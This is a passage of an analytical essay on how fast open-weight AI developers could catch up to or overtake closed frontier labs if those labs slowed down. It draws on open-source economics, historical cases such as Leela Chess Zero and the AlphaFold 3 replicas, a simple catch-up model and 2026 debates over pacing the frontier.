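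Part of Microsoft Office's advantage came from its file formats rather than its quality. People exchange Word and Excel files, so a competitor has to reproduce those formats almost perfectly before anyone can switch without trouble. AI models have less of this protection because they take in and produce ordinary text. Moonshot, for example, could test K3 inside Anthropic's own coding program.

### Whether open projects invent or imitate

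In 2005 Krzysztof Klincewicz classified the 500 most active projects on SourceForge, then the main site for sharing open-source code. University of Warsaw's *Open source and innovation* summarises the results, which come to the following numbers of projects:

| What the project did | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Brought existing or similar technology to existing markets | 436 | 87.2% |
| Modified a platform | 52 | 10.4% |
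| Produced a radical invention | 5 | 1.0% |
| Modified a technology | 4 | 0.8% |
| Took existing technology to a new market | 3 | 0.6% |

The results count against the idea that open communities are especially inventive, but they don't show that companies are more inventive. Klincewicz did not compare the 500 projects with a matching sample of commercial programs, and many commercial programs also resemble existing products. Linux and Apache were developed on their own sites, so the sample probably left out the best-known successes. Asay (2005), in *Open Source Not Innovative*, called the study a "great first attempt" and stressed how hard innovation is to measure. Benkeltoum (2025), in *The Evaluation of Open Source Software Innovativeness*, still saw a lack of criteria for measuring it, and made a new assessment from almost 500 case studies. Some inventions also lie outside the code. Riehle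 counts copyleft as a legal innovation. This licence condition requires people who distribute a modified program to share their changes on the same terms.

Klincewicz and Miyazaki (2005), in *How innovative is open source software*, suggest why so many projects were "me-too" products. Developers often start a new program that does much the same as an existing one, and the two then compete for scarce programmers because open projects don't merge as companies in that position might. People with a new idea also have no equivalent of a venture capitalist to judge it and find them help. Lack of interest from developers wasn't the problem, since the more inventive projects attracted more of them on average.

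Klincewicz and Miyazaki warn against confusing community projects with companies that use an open licence, because companies have clear financial reasons to innovate. Moonshot and DeepSeek are such companies, and their record of publishing new training methods is better evidence of how much they innovate than any survey of SourceForge projects.

The point about duplication does apply to AI. About a dozen open-weight developers each pay for their own models, several of which are very large. If 12 developers with equal budgets pooled their money, they could train one base model with 12 times the compute each could afford alone. They would lose the benefit of trying different designs, though they can already learn from each other's results through published techniques.

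### Why people and companies contribute

Lerner and Tirole set out to explain why skilled programmers would work for nothing. In their account, a programmer joins a project if the total payoff is positive:

net benefit = (benefit now − cost now) + later reward

A programmer working on a project may benefit immediately by earning a wage or fixing a bug that has been causing them trouble. The later reward is a better job, access to investors or the respect of other programmers. This reward is larger when the right people can see the work and judge the programmer's talent from it. Open code makes that easier because anyone can check who wrote a part and how difficult it was. Universities also use free code, so many students already know it when they start work.

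This explains why operating systems, compilers and web servers, which programmers use and judge, did better than office software. Office software needs a lot of work on manuals, easy menus and compatibility with old files, which helps ordinary users but earns programmers less admiration.

Companies contribute when a free program raises demand for something else they sell. For example, *The Dynamics of Open Source Contributors* describes how IBM built a consulting business around open-source software. A company that gives away its own product has to gain more on the related business than it loses on the product. Suppose it earns $5 million a year from a program that trails the market leader and $40 million from consulting. If publishing the program raised the consulting profit by a fifth, the company would gain $8 million and lose at most $5 million. If the program led its market and earned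 $500 million, an $8 million gain would not justify publishing it.

Lerner and Tirole concluded that companies are most tempted to publish their code when they are too small to compete or are falling behind. Meta and Alibaba fit this pattern, which is another reason to doubt that a new leader would keep publishing its weights.

### Patches and training runs

Lerner and Tirole argue that an open project succeeds only if its leaders can divide the work among teams that need little contact with one another. Linux divides well, so someone could fix a driver for one sound card in an evening without understanding the rest of the code. The first version of Linux had a few tens of thousands of lines, and Torvalds advertised how much remained for others to do. By 2017 the project was accepting 8.5 changes an hour and releasing a new version every nine or ten weeks (Linux Foundation, 2017).

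A base model can't be built up from small, separate contributions like a sound-card driver. Its developer has to commit to a size, a design and a supply of text, then pay for the whole training run. K3's run probably cost $20 to $65 million, excluding research. A thousand people with $50,000 each could cover that, but they would have to agree on one model and hand over the money before anyone knew how well it would work. Pooled training, in which contributors supply the chips, still requires a single plan.

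The results are also harder to combine. If one programmer fixes a printer driver and another fixes a network driver, Linux can include both fixes. Two teams that train copies of the same model change many of the same numbers, and their changes interact. Take a toy model with only two weights:

output = a × b × input

Weights a and b both start at 1, and the output should be four times the input. One team sets a to 4, the other sets b to 4, and both models are correct. The combined model is wrong whether the teams average their weights, which gives 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, or add both changes to the original, which gives 4 × 4 = 16.

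Researchers have had some success averaging large models trained from the same base model, especially when training had changed it only slightly. DiLoCo also averages weights, but its sites return to shared weights at the end of every round. Two models with different designs, such as K3 and GLM-5.3, have no matching weights to average. If Moonshot releases a K4 with a new design, everyone who improved K3 will have to repeat their training on K4.

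Lerner and Tirole distinguish source code, which programmers can read and change, from the finished program, a string of ones and zeros that is very hard to alter. They don't count a free program as open source if it comes without its source code. Most open-weight models resemble that kind of program. Fine-tuning makes weights much easier to modify than a finished program, but it doesn't let a user correct the training data and rebuild the model, whereas a programmer can rebuild Linux in minutes on a fast machine.

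The software comparison works better for the tools and methods around the weights than for the weights themselves. PyTorch, which developers use to train models, and vLLM, which runs them, are open-source programs that many people improve through small contributions. Published training methods also accumulate, much as patches from rival companies do in Linux. But these methods improve a model only after somebody pays to train with them. After a slowdown, a broad community could keep making training cheaper, while a few organisations would still have to pay for the training runs.

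### The companies behind Linux

Companies have paid for most of the work on Linux for many years, so it is a mistake to treat it as a volunteer project in contrast to frontier models. An early survey found that employers paid between 70 and 95% of Linux developers, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Linux Foundation Survey Confirms Professionalism of Linux Kernel*. The Linux Foundation put unpaid developers' share of contributions at 11.8% in 2014 and 8.2% in 2017. It attributed the low share to a shortage of kernel developers, which meant that volunteers who did good work soon received job offers.

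More than 1,400 companies had contributed to the Linux kernel by 2017. The largest sponsors included Intel, Red Hat, IBM, Samsung, Google and AMD, several of which compete directly. An earlier Linux Foundation report, quoted in Dice's *Linux Kernel's Biggest Backers* (2015), called Linux a common resource built by companies that are "fierce competitors in other areas".

So the need for corporate money doesn't by itself set AI apart from open-source software. Nvidia and Amazon pay for open models for much the same reason that Intel and IBM pay for Linux, to sell products and services that go with them. The amounts needed aren't impossible to raise either. If K3 took $100 to $500 million of research and development compute, splitting that equally among 1,400 companies would cost each about $71,000 to $357,000.

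The harder problem is getting companies to pay. When Intel writes Linux code to support its own chips, it gets most of the benefit, so it has a reason to act even if nobody else does. A free base model helps everyone about equally. Suppose a model costs $100 million and 1,000 companies would each gain $1 million from it. Together they would gain ten times the cost, but any company that built it alone would lose $99 million, so each would prefer to let the others pay. Lerner and Tirole expected this free-riding to limit corporate subsidies unless the companies that benefited formed a consortium, which Lambert also proposes for open models.

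Moonshot's investors or Nvidia may still pay for a model without partners, but each model would then depend on one company, and Linux no longer does. Intel was the largest contributor to one Linux release in 2025, with 12% of the changes. If Intel withdrew, other companies would still have the full source code and could maintain the parts they needed, but if Moonshot stopped publishing, someone else would have to pay for the next base model.

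## Cases in which a closed AI leader stopped or withheld a system

Chess is the closest thing to a test of what open developers do after a closed AI leader stops. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the strongest chess program in 2017 and then turned to other problems. AlphaFold 3, GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 are weaker tests, because their developers only withheld them and kept working on better systems. They are evidence of how fast open groups can match a closed system, but not of how those groups progress when nobody is ahead of them.

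### AlphaZero and the volunteers

DeepMind's program, AlphaZero, started with only the rules of chess. Its neural network looks at a position and gives each move a probability p, along with a value v, its estimate of the final result. A search then tries out 800 continuations and produces better move probabilities, π. AlphaZero plays millions of games against itself in this way, and training changes the network to reduce

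loss = (z − v)² − Σ π × log p

where z is the actual result of the game. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large weights.) The network learns to guess what the search would have found, which makes the next search stronger.

DeepMind described AlphaZero's method but released neither the program nor its weights. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that training took nine hours and 44 million games. Google used 5,000 of its own AI chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, the leading open-source chess program, winning 28 and losing none.

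Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, announced an open-source imitation, Leela Chess Zero, in January 2018. *Chessformer* (2026) explains that playing the training games takes by far the most computation of any part of the method, because each position requires hundreds of network evaluations. But the games don't depend on each other, so volunteers could run them on their own computers and send them to a central server, which trained the next network. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) notes that this removed the need for a large computing cluster.

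Leela finished last in the bottom division of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) that April, and its only win came when its opponent crashed. It improved quickly over the summer and then stalled. By December the project had gone almost six months without a better network and was losing volunteers, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* (2019).

Part of the trouble was that DeepMind hadn't disclosed some important settings. At each step, the search picks the move with the highest value of

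Q + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, N is the number of continuations tried from the position, and n is the number that began with this move. A high c makes the search spend more time on unlikely moves. The volunteers had been using a c of 5, but a fuller DeepMind paper on 6 December gave 2.4. For a move with a 5% probability that the search has tried nine times out of 800, the change cuts the bonus from 0.71 to 0.34. DeepMind also revealed that AlphaZero stopped choosing moves partly at random after the first 15 moves of a training game. Leela had chosen moves partly at random throughout each game, and its developers blamed this for its poor endgames.

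The Leela Chess Zero project told its volunteers that the new paper came with pseudocode, an outline of the training program. In *Alphazero news*, matthewlai (2018), a member of the AlphaZero team, wrote that DeepMind had now released "more or less all relevant details" and hoped Leela would catch up. Another participant in the forum discussion estimated that Leela still needed two and a half times AlphaZero's speed advantage over Stockfish to get similar results. The volunteers tried DeepMind's settings and found them better than their own. A planned change in Leela's training schedule also contributed to its progress later that month.

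In May 2019 Leela beat Stockfish 53.5–46.5 in the TCEC final. In games that started from an earlier set of TCEC openings, AlphaZero had won 17% against Stockfish 8 and lost 8%, a score of 54.5%. Leela did almost as well against a newer, stronger Stockfish. The hardware differed, but Leela had probably reached about AlphaZero's level 17 months after the first AlphaZero paper.

DeepMind's own researchers later supplied better evidence. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, held a tournament in which AlphaZero and Leela each searched 400 continuations per move. On the Elo scale, which turns results into ratings, Leela came out at 2858 and AlphaZero at 2470. A lead of 388 points predicts a score of

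1 / (1 + 10^(−388/400)) ≈ 90%

The researchers warn that comparisons between engines have many caveats, including that they used Leela's largest available network, which probably needed more computing for each continuation. The network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) largely removes that concern. Without search, it was rated 2105, compared with 1620 for AlphaZero's network, and it used an eighth of the computation. Monroe and Chalmers trained it on a single chip, using 53 million games that Leela's volunteers had already generated.

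The volunteers had played more than 2.5 billion games by June 2025, about 57 times AlphaZero's 44 million. They were adding around a million a day, enough to match AlphaZero's total in about six weeks.

### Stockfish after AlphaZero

Stockfish had long judged positions with rules that experts wrote by hand. On 6 August 2020 it gained a small neural network, an idea from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. The network runs fast on ordinary processors because each move changes only part of the calculation. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the network added 93 Elo points, plus or minus about two, in one test of 60,000 games. Stockfish also reported that the first official version with the network won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against its predecessor. Stockfish beat Leela in the next TCEC final, and Leela has not won a final since.

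Leela still helped its rival Stockfish improve, because Stockfish's developers trained version 14 partly on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated. Thinking Machines similarly used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Stockfish 14 was at least 400 Elo points stronger than version 7, a top engine in 2016, which is a gain of about 80 points a year.

AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish 8 was much smaller. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported in *AlphaZero* that it won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six, which is equivalent to a lead of about 52 rating points. Even if version 8 was 100 points stronger than version 7, Stockfish 14 would be roughly 250 points above AlphaZero. Ratings don't add up exactly across such different programs, but the margin is large.

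Open chess developers thus kept advancing for years after the closed leader stopped, but they had an unusually good start. Stockfish was already a champion before AlphaZero, with experienced programmers and a large testing system. DeepMind also eventually explained almost everything it had done.

### AlphaFold 3 and its replicas

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with drugs, DNA and other molecules. Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery spinoff, Isomorphic Labs, announced the model in May 2024. They described its design in detail but withheld the code and offered access only through a website. More than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. DeepMind soon promised to release more, and that November it published the code for non-commercial use and offered the weights to academics on request, according to Human Progress' *AI Protein Prediction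 Tool AlphaFold3 Is Now More Open*.

Open-weight rivals arrived at about the same time. Chai Discovery, a start-up backed by OpenAI, released Chai-1 in September 2024, and a group led by MIT researchers released Boltz-1 in November, just over six months after AlphaFold 3's announcement. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025) explain in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* that they first rebuilt AlphaFold 3 from its published description and then changed parts of it. They trained on a public database of protein structures and about 270,000 examples from OpenFold, an earlier open project. Training AlphaFold 3 had taken about four times as much computing. MIT News' *Researchers introduce Boltz-1 open-source model predicting biomolecular structures* lists the US National Science Foundation, a US defence agency and a cancer research partnership among the funders.

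Wohlwend and colleagues reported that Boltz-1 matched AlphaFold 3's accuracy, but tests by others found a gap. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* compared AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on antibodies and T-cell receptors, which the immune system uses to recognise threats. With 100 predictions per case from each model, AlphaFold 3 generally did best. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* ranks the later Boltz-2 above Boltz-1 but slightly below AlphaFold 3. *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3* claims only that another open model, RosettaFold-3, narrows the gap.

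The first open model with a credible claim to have passed AlphaFold 3 was Protenix-v1, from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes the model, which ByteDance released in February 2026. ByteDance says Protenix-v1 beats AlphaFold 3 on a range of tests when both have the same training data cut-off date, model size and computing per prediction. If so, open developers took six months to come close to AlphaFold 3 and 21 months to pass it. AlphaFold 3 had not changed in that time, but Isomorphic could have improved its private version.

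Drug companies had a strong reason to help replicate AlphaFold 3, because its terms ruled out commercial use. In October 2025 OpenFold, whose consortium is open to pharmaceutical companies, launched a preview of its own replica, OpenFold3, for anyone to use, including companies, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. OpenFold then still listed full parity with AlphaFold 3 as a goal. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium reported competitive results on most tasks, though not yet on antibodies, and published its training data so that others could rebuild the model.

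### GPT-3 and BLOOM

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and sold access through an API. Its paper described the model's size, design and mixture of training text, but OpenAI did not release the weights or training code. Training the 175-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

EleutherAI, then a volunteer collective, released GPT-NeoX-20B, a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size, in February 2022. It trained the model on chips supplied by the cloud company CoreWeave. Meta followed in May with OPT-175B, whose weights researchers could request. In July, BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, released the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM. BigScience trained it for about three and a half months on a French public supercomputer, with a computing grant worth about €3 million.

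OPT-175B came out 23 months after GPT-3, and BLOOM almost 26 months after. Stanford's HELM evaluation in late 2022 put OPT slightly above the original GPT-3 and BLOOM slightly below it. The open models had roughly matched GPT-3, but OpenAI had already replaced it with text-davinci-002, which was trained further to follow instructions and scored far above all three. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November.

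Money alone doesn't explain the delay, since BLOOM cost only a few million euros. Few people outside the big laboratories had ever trained a model that large, and Meta's engineers had to restart OPT by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures. Moonshot and DeepSeek now have that experience, which probably helps explain why open models trail closed ones by months instead of years.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

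OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and admitted users gradually from a waiting list. Stability AI, a London start-up, released the weights of Stable Diffusion on 22 August, four and a half months later. Stable Diffusion's final training reportedly cost about $600,000.

Stable Diffusion differed enough from DALL-E 2 that it was not really a replica. Both systems turn random noise into a picture in small steps, but Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image with 48 times fewer numbers, which makes it much cheaper to train and use. Researchers in Munich and at the company Runway had published this method in December 2021, before anyone outside OpenAI had seen DALL-E 2. Stable Diffusion still relied on OpenAI for one part, the openly released text model it uses to interpret the user's request.

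Users could run Stable Diffusion at home and train it on their own pictures, which DALL-E 2 didn't allow. Image quality is harder to compare. In 2023, OpenAI found in its tests that SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, followed instructions about as well as DALL-E 2, and that OpenAI's next system, DALL-E 3, did much better than either.

### Which conditions helped

| Closed system | What the leader disclosed | Cost of the open effort | Time to a rough match | Did open developers pass it? |
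|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The method, then nearly all settings a year later | Donated computing for billions of games | About 17 months | Yes, by a wide margin |
| AlphaFold 3 | A detailed design, then code and restricted weights | About a quarter of the original's computing (Boltz-1) | 6 months, with weaknesses on antibodies | Probably, after 21 months |
| GPT-3 | Size, design and data mixture | About €3 million (BLOOM) | 23 months | Not before OpenAI had replaced it |
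| DALL-E 2 | The method and one related model | About $600,000 | 4.5 months | In flexibility, but not clearly in quality |

Open developers went furthest in chess, where they had a published recipe, training work that volunteers could divide among themselves, and a clear measure of progress. Frontier language models in 2026 only partly meet these conditions. Open developers can read each other's recipes but not those of the closed laboratories, so they might get stuck on an undisclosed detail, as Leela did. After a stop, the leader might not publish a new paper that would help them.

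Training is also no longer cheap. A volunteer project could not come close to training a base model like Kimi K3's, though a well-funded company could. Reinforcement learning could be divided among scattered machines, much as volunteers' computers divided the work of playing Leela's training games, but base training is harder to divide.

A clear measure of improvement may matter most for progress beyond the level the closed leader had reached. Stockfish's developers can play 60,000 games and detect an improvement of a few Elo points, and a chess rating has no maximum. Language model developers can similarly measure programming ability with automatic tests, though those benchmarks become less useful over time. They have no such test for whether a model has become a better scientist. Open progress would therefore probably hold up better in programming and mathematics than in open-ended research.

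These cases are also famous partly because open groups succeeded, so they give too favourable a picture. OpenAI retired OpenAI Five, its program for playing the video game Dota 2, after it beat the world champions in April 2019, and no open group is known to have built an equal. This is so even though OpenAI later published the method, training took only about a fifth of GPT-3's operations, and wins are a clear measure of performance. Few people needed a better Dota player, whereas chess players wanted stronger analysis and drug companies wanted a model they could use commercially. Language models have far more potential users than any of these systems, but those users might be content with a free model that matched the old frontier.

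## Models and arguments about what a slowdown would do

A few past cases show how long catching up took, but each depended on its own circumstances. For language models, a simple calculation is a better starting point because it separates how far behind open developers are from how fast they would progress alone. Analysts who have published forecasts of a slowdown disagree mainly about that speed.

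### A catch-up model

Suppose open models trail the leading closed model by a score gap of G points when the leader stops, and then improve by r points a year. They reach the old frontier after

T = G / r

years. From then on they are the frontier, and it moves at r. If the leader would otherwise have gained p points a year, the stop delays the arrival of a level X points above the old frontier by

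D = (G + X) / r − X / p

The table assumes a gap of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and sets p to 14 points a year, the closed frontier's recent pace. X is also 14, so the last two columns concern a level that the leader would have reached in 12 months. The numbers are illustrative.

| Open progress after the stop (r) | Time to reach the old frontier | Time to go 14 points beyond it | Delay caused by the stop |
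|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 7 months | 19 months | 7 months |
| 7 points a year | 14 months | 38 months | 26 months |
| 2 points a year | 4 years | 11 years | 10 years |

If open models improve by 14 points a year, the stop delays progress by seven months, no matter how far ahead one looks. At any lower rate, the delay grows over time. Halving the speed of open progress doubles the time to reach the old frontier but nearly quadruples the delay at the higher level.

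Open developers' past progress suggests a rate near the top of the table. Epoch AI scores DeepSeek-R1 at 139.7 and Kimi K3, whose weights came out 18 months later, at 157.3, a gain of nearly 12 points a year. But open developers had closed models to learn from throughout that period. The gap also changes with every release. If it were 12 points, the waits in the second column would be 10 months, 21 months and six years.

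These waits are different from the measured lag, even when the numbers are similar. If open and closed models both gain 14 points a year, open models stay seven months behind indefinitely. If closed models then stop improving and open models keep their pace, open models catch up in seven months. Epoch AI's published average lag of four months is shorter because Epoch counts near ties as catching up.

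The estimated lag also depends on the index. StanislavKrym, replying to Abu Baker (2026) in the LessWrong thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, gives Kimi K3.1 Pro an ECI score of 162, which GPT-5.5 Pro first exceeded on 23 April. That puts K3.1 Pro 195 days behind when its weights came out, compared with 64 days on the Progress Index.

### The model under each kind of brake

Delaying releases holds back the public frontier but not the closed laboratories' internal progress. Suppose the laboratories release nothing for six months but keep improving at 14 points a year, while open developers, with no new models to query, slow to 7. The gap between public models shrinks from 8 points to 4.5, so open developers appear to be catching up. When the laboratories release what they have built, the gap jumps to 11.5 points, wider than before the delay.

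The June 2026 order against Anthropic's two newest models, which the Council on Foreign Relations traces to the Commerce Department, caused a much shorter delay. The models were off the market for twenty days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). At 14 points a year, open developers would gain less than one point in that time.

A limit on closed laboratories' training is the case in the table, provided that it stops their progress completely. Most proposals would only slow it. If the leaders still gain q points a year, open models draw level after

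T = G / (r − q)

years, and only if r is larger than q. With the leaders slowed to 7 points a year and open developers still at 14, an 8-point gap lasts 14 months. If open developers slow to 7 as well, they never catch up. A moderate slowdown could therefore last much longer than a full stop without costing the closed laboratories their lead.

A limit on all training above a threshold would stop the leaders first. Kimi K3's base run probably took between 0.9 and 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so under a limit of 10²⁶ Moonshot could still build a base model with roughly four to eleven times as much compute. If that room let open developers gain 14 points a year for six more months, and efficiency gains alone then added 2 points a year, they would close an 8-point gap to the old frontier in a year, with 7 of those points coming in the first six months. Going 14 points beyond the old frontier would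 take another seven years.

### How much of the followers' progress is their own

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, argue that what matters is the gap that would exist if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic chips, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased reinforcement learning environments, espionage, returning researchers and help from American models. They single out distillation because its effect is plausibly large and governments and laboratories could do something about it.

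In the catch-up model, r is the yearly progress open developers make on their own, plus whatever remains of the progress they derive from closed developers. Open developers have recently gained 12 points a year. If a slowdown halved that rate, they would take 16 months to close an 8-point gap. If it cut the rate by only a sixth, they would take under ten months.

A single percentage doesn't show how differently the items on that list behave, though. Smuggled chips keep running after a stop, and returning researchers keep what they know. Distillation stays useful until the student model matches its teacher. So r would probably start close to its old value and fall as open models neared the frozen frontier, which would make overtaking it harder than catching up.

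*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the raw American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. By the formula T = L / s, China would continue at between one third and two thirds of its former speed. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is more plausible than either extreme. It covers all Chinese developers, including any that stop publishing their weights.

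The blog post *America First* argues that if Chinese laboratories mostly follow public American models, slowing those models alone might slow everyone, without a treaty. The post admits that this is speculation and that nobody has measured how much of a foreign model's ability derives from American ones. It also acknowledges that American laboratories now use techniques pioneered by Chinese ones, so some of the dependence runs the other way.

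The size of this dependence also affects the standard argument against slowing down alone. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) uses game theory to argue that a unilateral slowdown doesn't work. In the simplest version, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. This assumes that each country sets its own speed independently. If the follower's speed depends partly on the leader's, the leader loses less by slowing down, because its rival slows too.

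### What a compute advantage can and cannot do

In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei claimed that China can't pass the United States without American chips. He based this on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more compute. The argument is sound for a race in which both sides use all their chips. It doesn't apply if the frontier stops advancing, because a shortage of chips would then affect only how long followers take to reach it.

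That shortage will probably continue. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. Its chips would be expensive and less advanced than the best, so Chinese developers would keep relying partly on smuggled chips.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. Parrack argues that the United States can accept such a slowdown mainly because of its compute advantage over China, which Parrack puts at about nine to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of total capacity at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, a ratio of a little over six to one.

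The advantage of a single company is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Research speeds up less than compute because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The two figures fit the rule

speed ratio = (compute ratio)^0.51

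so research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. An American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with 29% of its own compute. With twice the counterpart's compute, it would be about 40% faster and could spend the rest on safety, security and customers.

The same rule gives an independent estimate of r. If the leader gains 14 points a year, a rival working at 1/1.9 of its speed gains about 7.4, and an 8-point gap takes 13 months to close. That is very near Lifland and colleagues' estimate of a year. A tenfold compute gap would cut the rival's gain to about 4.3 points a year and lengthen the wait to 22 months. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

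Open developers have gained about 12 points a year, which is faster than Parrack's assumptions imply. Either help from closed models accounts for the extra progress, in which case open developers would slow down if closed development stopped, or research speed depends less on compute than Parrack assumes. The data fit both explanations.

Parrack discusses several ways the advantage could fail, including that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If an American lab had 3.5 times as much compute as each Chinese lab, four Chinese labs together would have slightly more than the American one. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. If a slowdown gave Chinese developers a chance to lead, Beijing could also have a reason to combine them.

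Parrack's case is about whether the United States would keep its advantage, not whether the frontier would stand still. A country with nine times the compute could let China catch up and then pull ahead again. That would reassure someone worried about national power, but it would do little for someone who wants nobody to build a certain kind of system until researchers know how to control it, because the time gained would end when China caught up.

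### The pacing measures of late 2026

In September, Amodei (2026) set out a goal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of slowing development enough to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He wrote that researchers could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure in that time. He proposed evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among democratic countries and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian ones. He also wants the United States to keep its lead.

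In the catch-up model, the last condition requires open progress to fall to 8 points a year or less for an 8-point lead to survive a complete stop of one year, and to 4 or less, under a third of the frontier's recent pace, for it to survive two years. Open progress would not have to fall as far if the slowdown were partial or the initial lead were larger. This helps explain why Amodei combines pacing with export controls and action against distillation. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei backs three bills on the subject, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

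In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He asked for legislation covering risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to develop the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

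The AI Futures Project ran these measures through its model of AI progress, in which AI systems take over more and more of the research. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the results as medians of wide distributions.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
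| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run while its research continued, so the run can start later with better methods. At the recent pace, two or three days is about a tenth of a point, which is too little for open developers to notice. The simple catch-up model would have treated the delay as six weeks without progress, a loss of 1.6 points.

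Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same AI Futures model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay exceeds the wait because each generation of models starts later. It stays this small because researchers keep working with the best model already cleared for use, which is only slightly weaker than the one still waiting. Gould and Bostock conclude that the present proposals would not gain the year or two that Amodei wants. Since the two analyses share a model, their agreement only weakly supports either.

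At the 2026 pace, 126 days of progress amounts to about 5 points, more than half of an 8-point gap. A 60-day wait for American companies alone would therefore erase much of their lead if open developers continued at full speed. The 14-day wait would reduce the lead by about 1.4 points. Abu Baker's claim that the leading American laboratories could slow down for a month without risking their position is consistent with these numbers.

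In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed a stricter version of the waiting period, under which companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. They expect the public to get new models before the laboratories' own researchers may use them, and they count this as an advantage because society has more time to respond. However, Moonshot, DeepSeek and any other Chinese developer with an account could also use the newest American model for their research while the company that built it was still waiting.

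Their other options depend on dividing up compute. A complete pause could require companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers. A milder rule would reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research with published results, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. Publishing the safety research would help prevent cheating, but some of it would probably also help open developers improve their models.

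Critics who want more time agree that the voluntary steps are small. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international deal, arguing that making superintelligence safe will take many years and the American lead is "nowhere near that long". The claim about the lead holds for every estimate of r in the table except the lowest.

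### Whether open models would take the market

The opposing case is that open developers can take customers from closed laboratories without reaching the frontier. *Are the US' AI models better than China's?* (Wu, 2026) argues that China is wearing down the margins on premium AI with models that are cheap enough and good enough for mass adoption. On this view, if American companies held back new models for six months, more customers would find that a free model did all they needed. Some would never return, and the closed laboratories would lose revenue that would have paid for their next models.

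Models much weaker than the best can handle many routine tasks. But the closed laboratories could keep selling their existing models, and the rules proposed by Lifland and colleagues would leave them much more compute for customers. Under the 5% research limit and 25% safety share, a laboratory that had split its compute equally between research and customers could serve 40% more customers, or 90% more without the safety share. It could cut its prices to attract them, so open developers would face cheaper rivals just as their own models became competitive.

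Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, expects the frontier laboratories to be fine and sees a greater need for open American alternatives. Anthropic's August revenue shows no lasting damage from the twenty-day withdrawal in June. But twenty days is too short to judge much about what would happen over six months, and no open model had yet come as close to the frontier as K3 did in July.

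A long release delay therefore poses a greater commercial risk than technical risk. It could shift money to open developers and raise r, but it would also leave them without new models to distil.

### Chips, people and money

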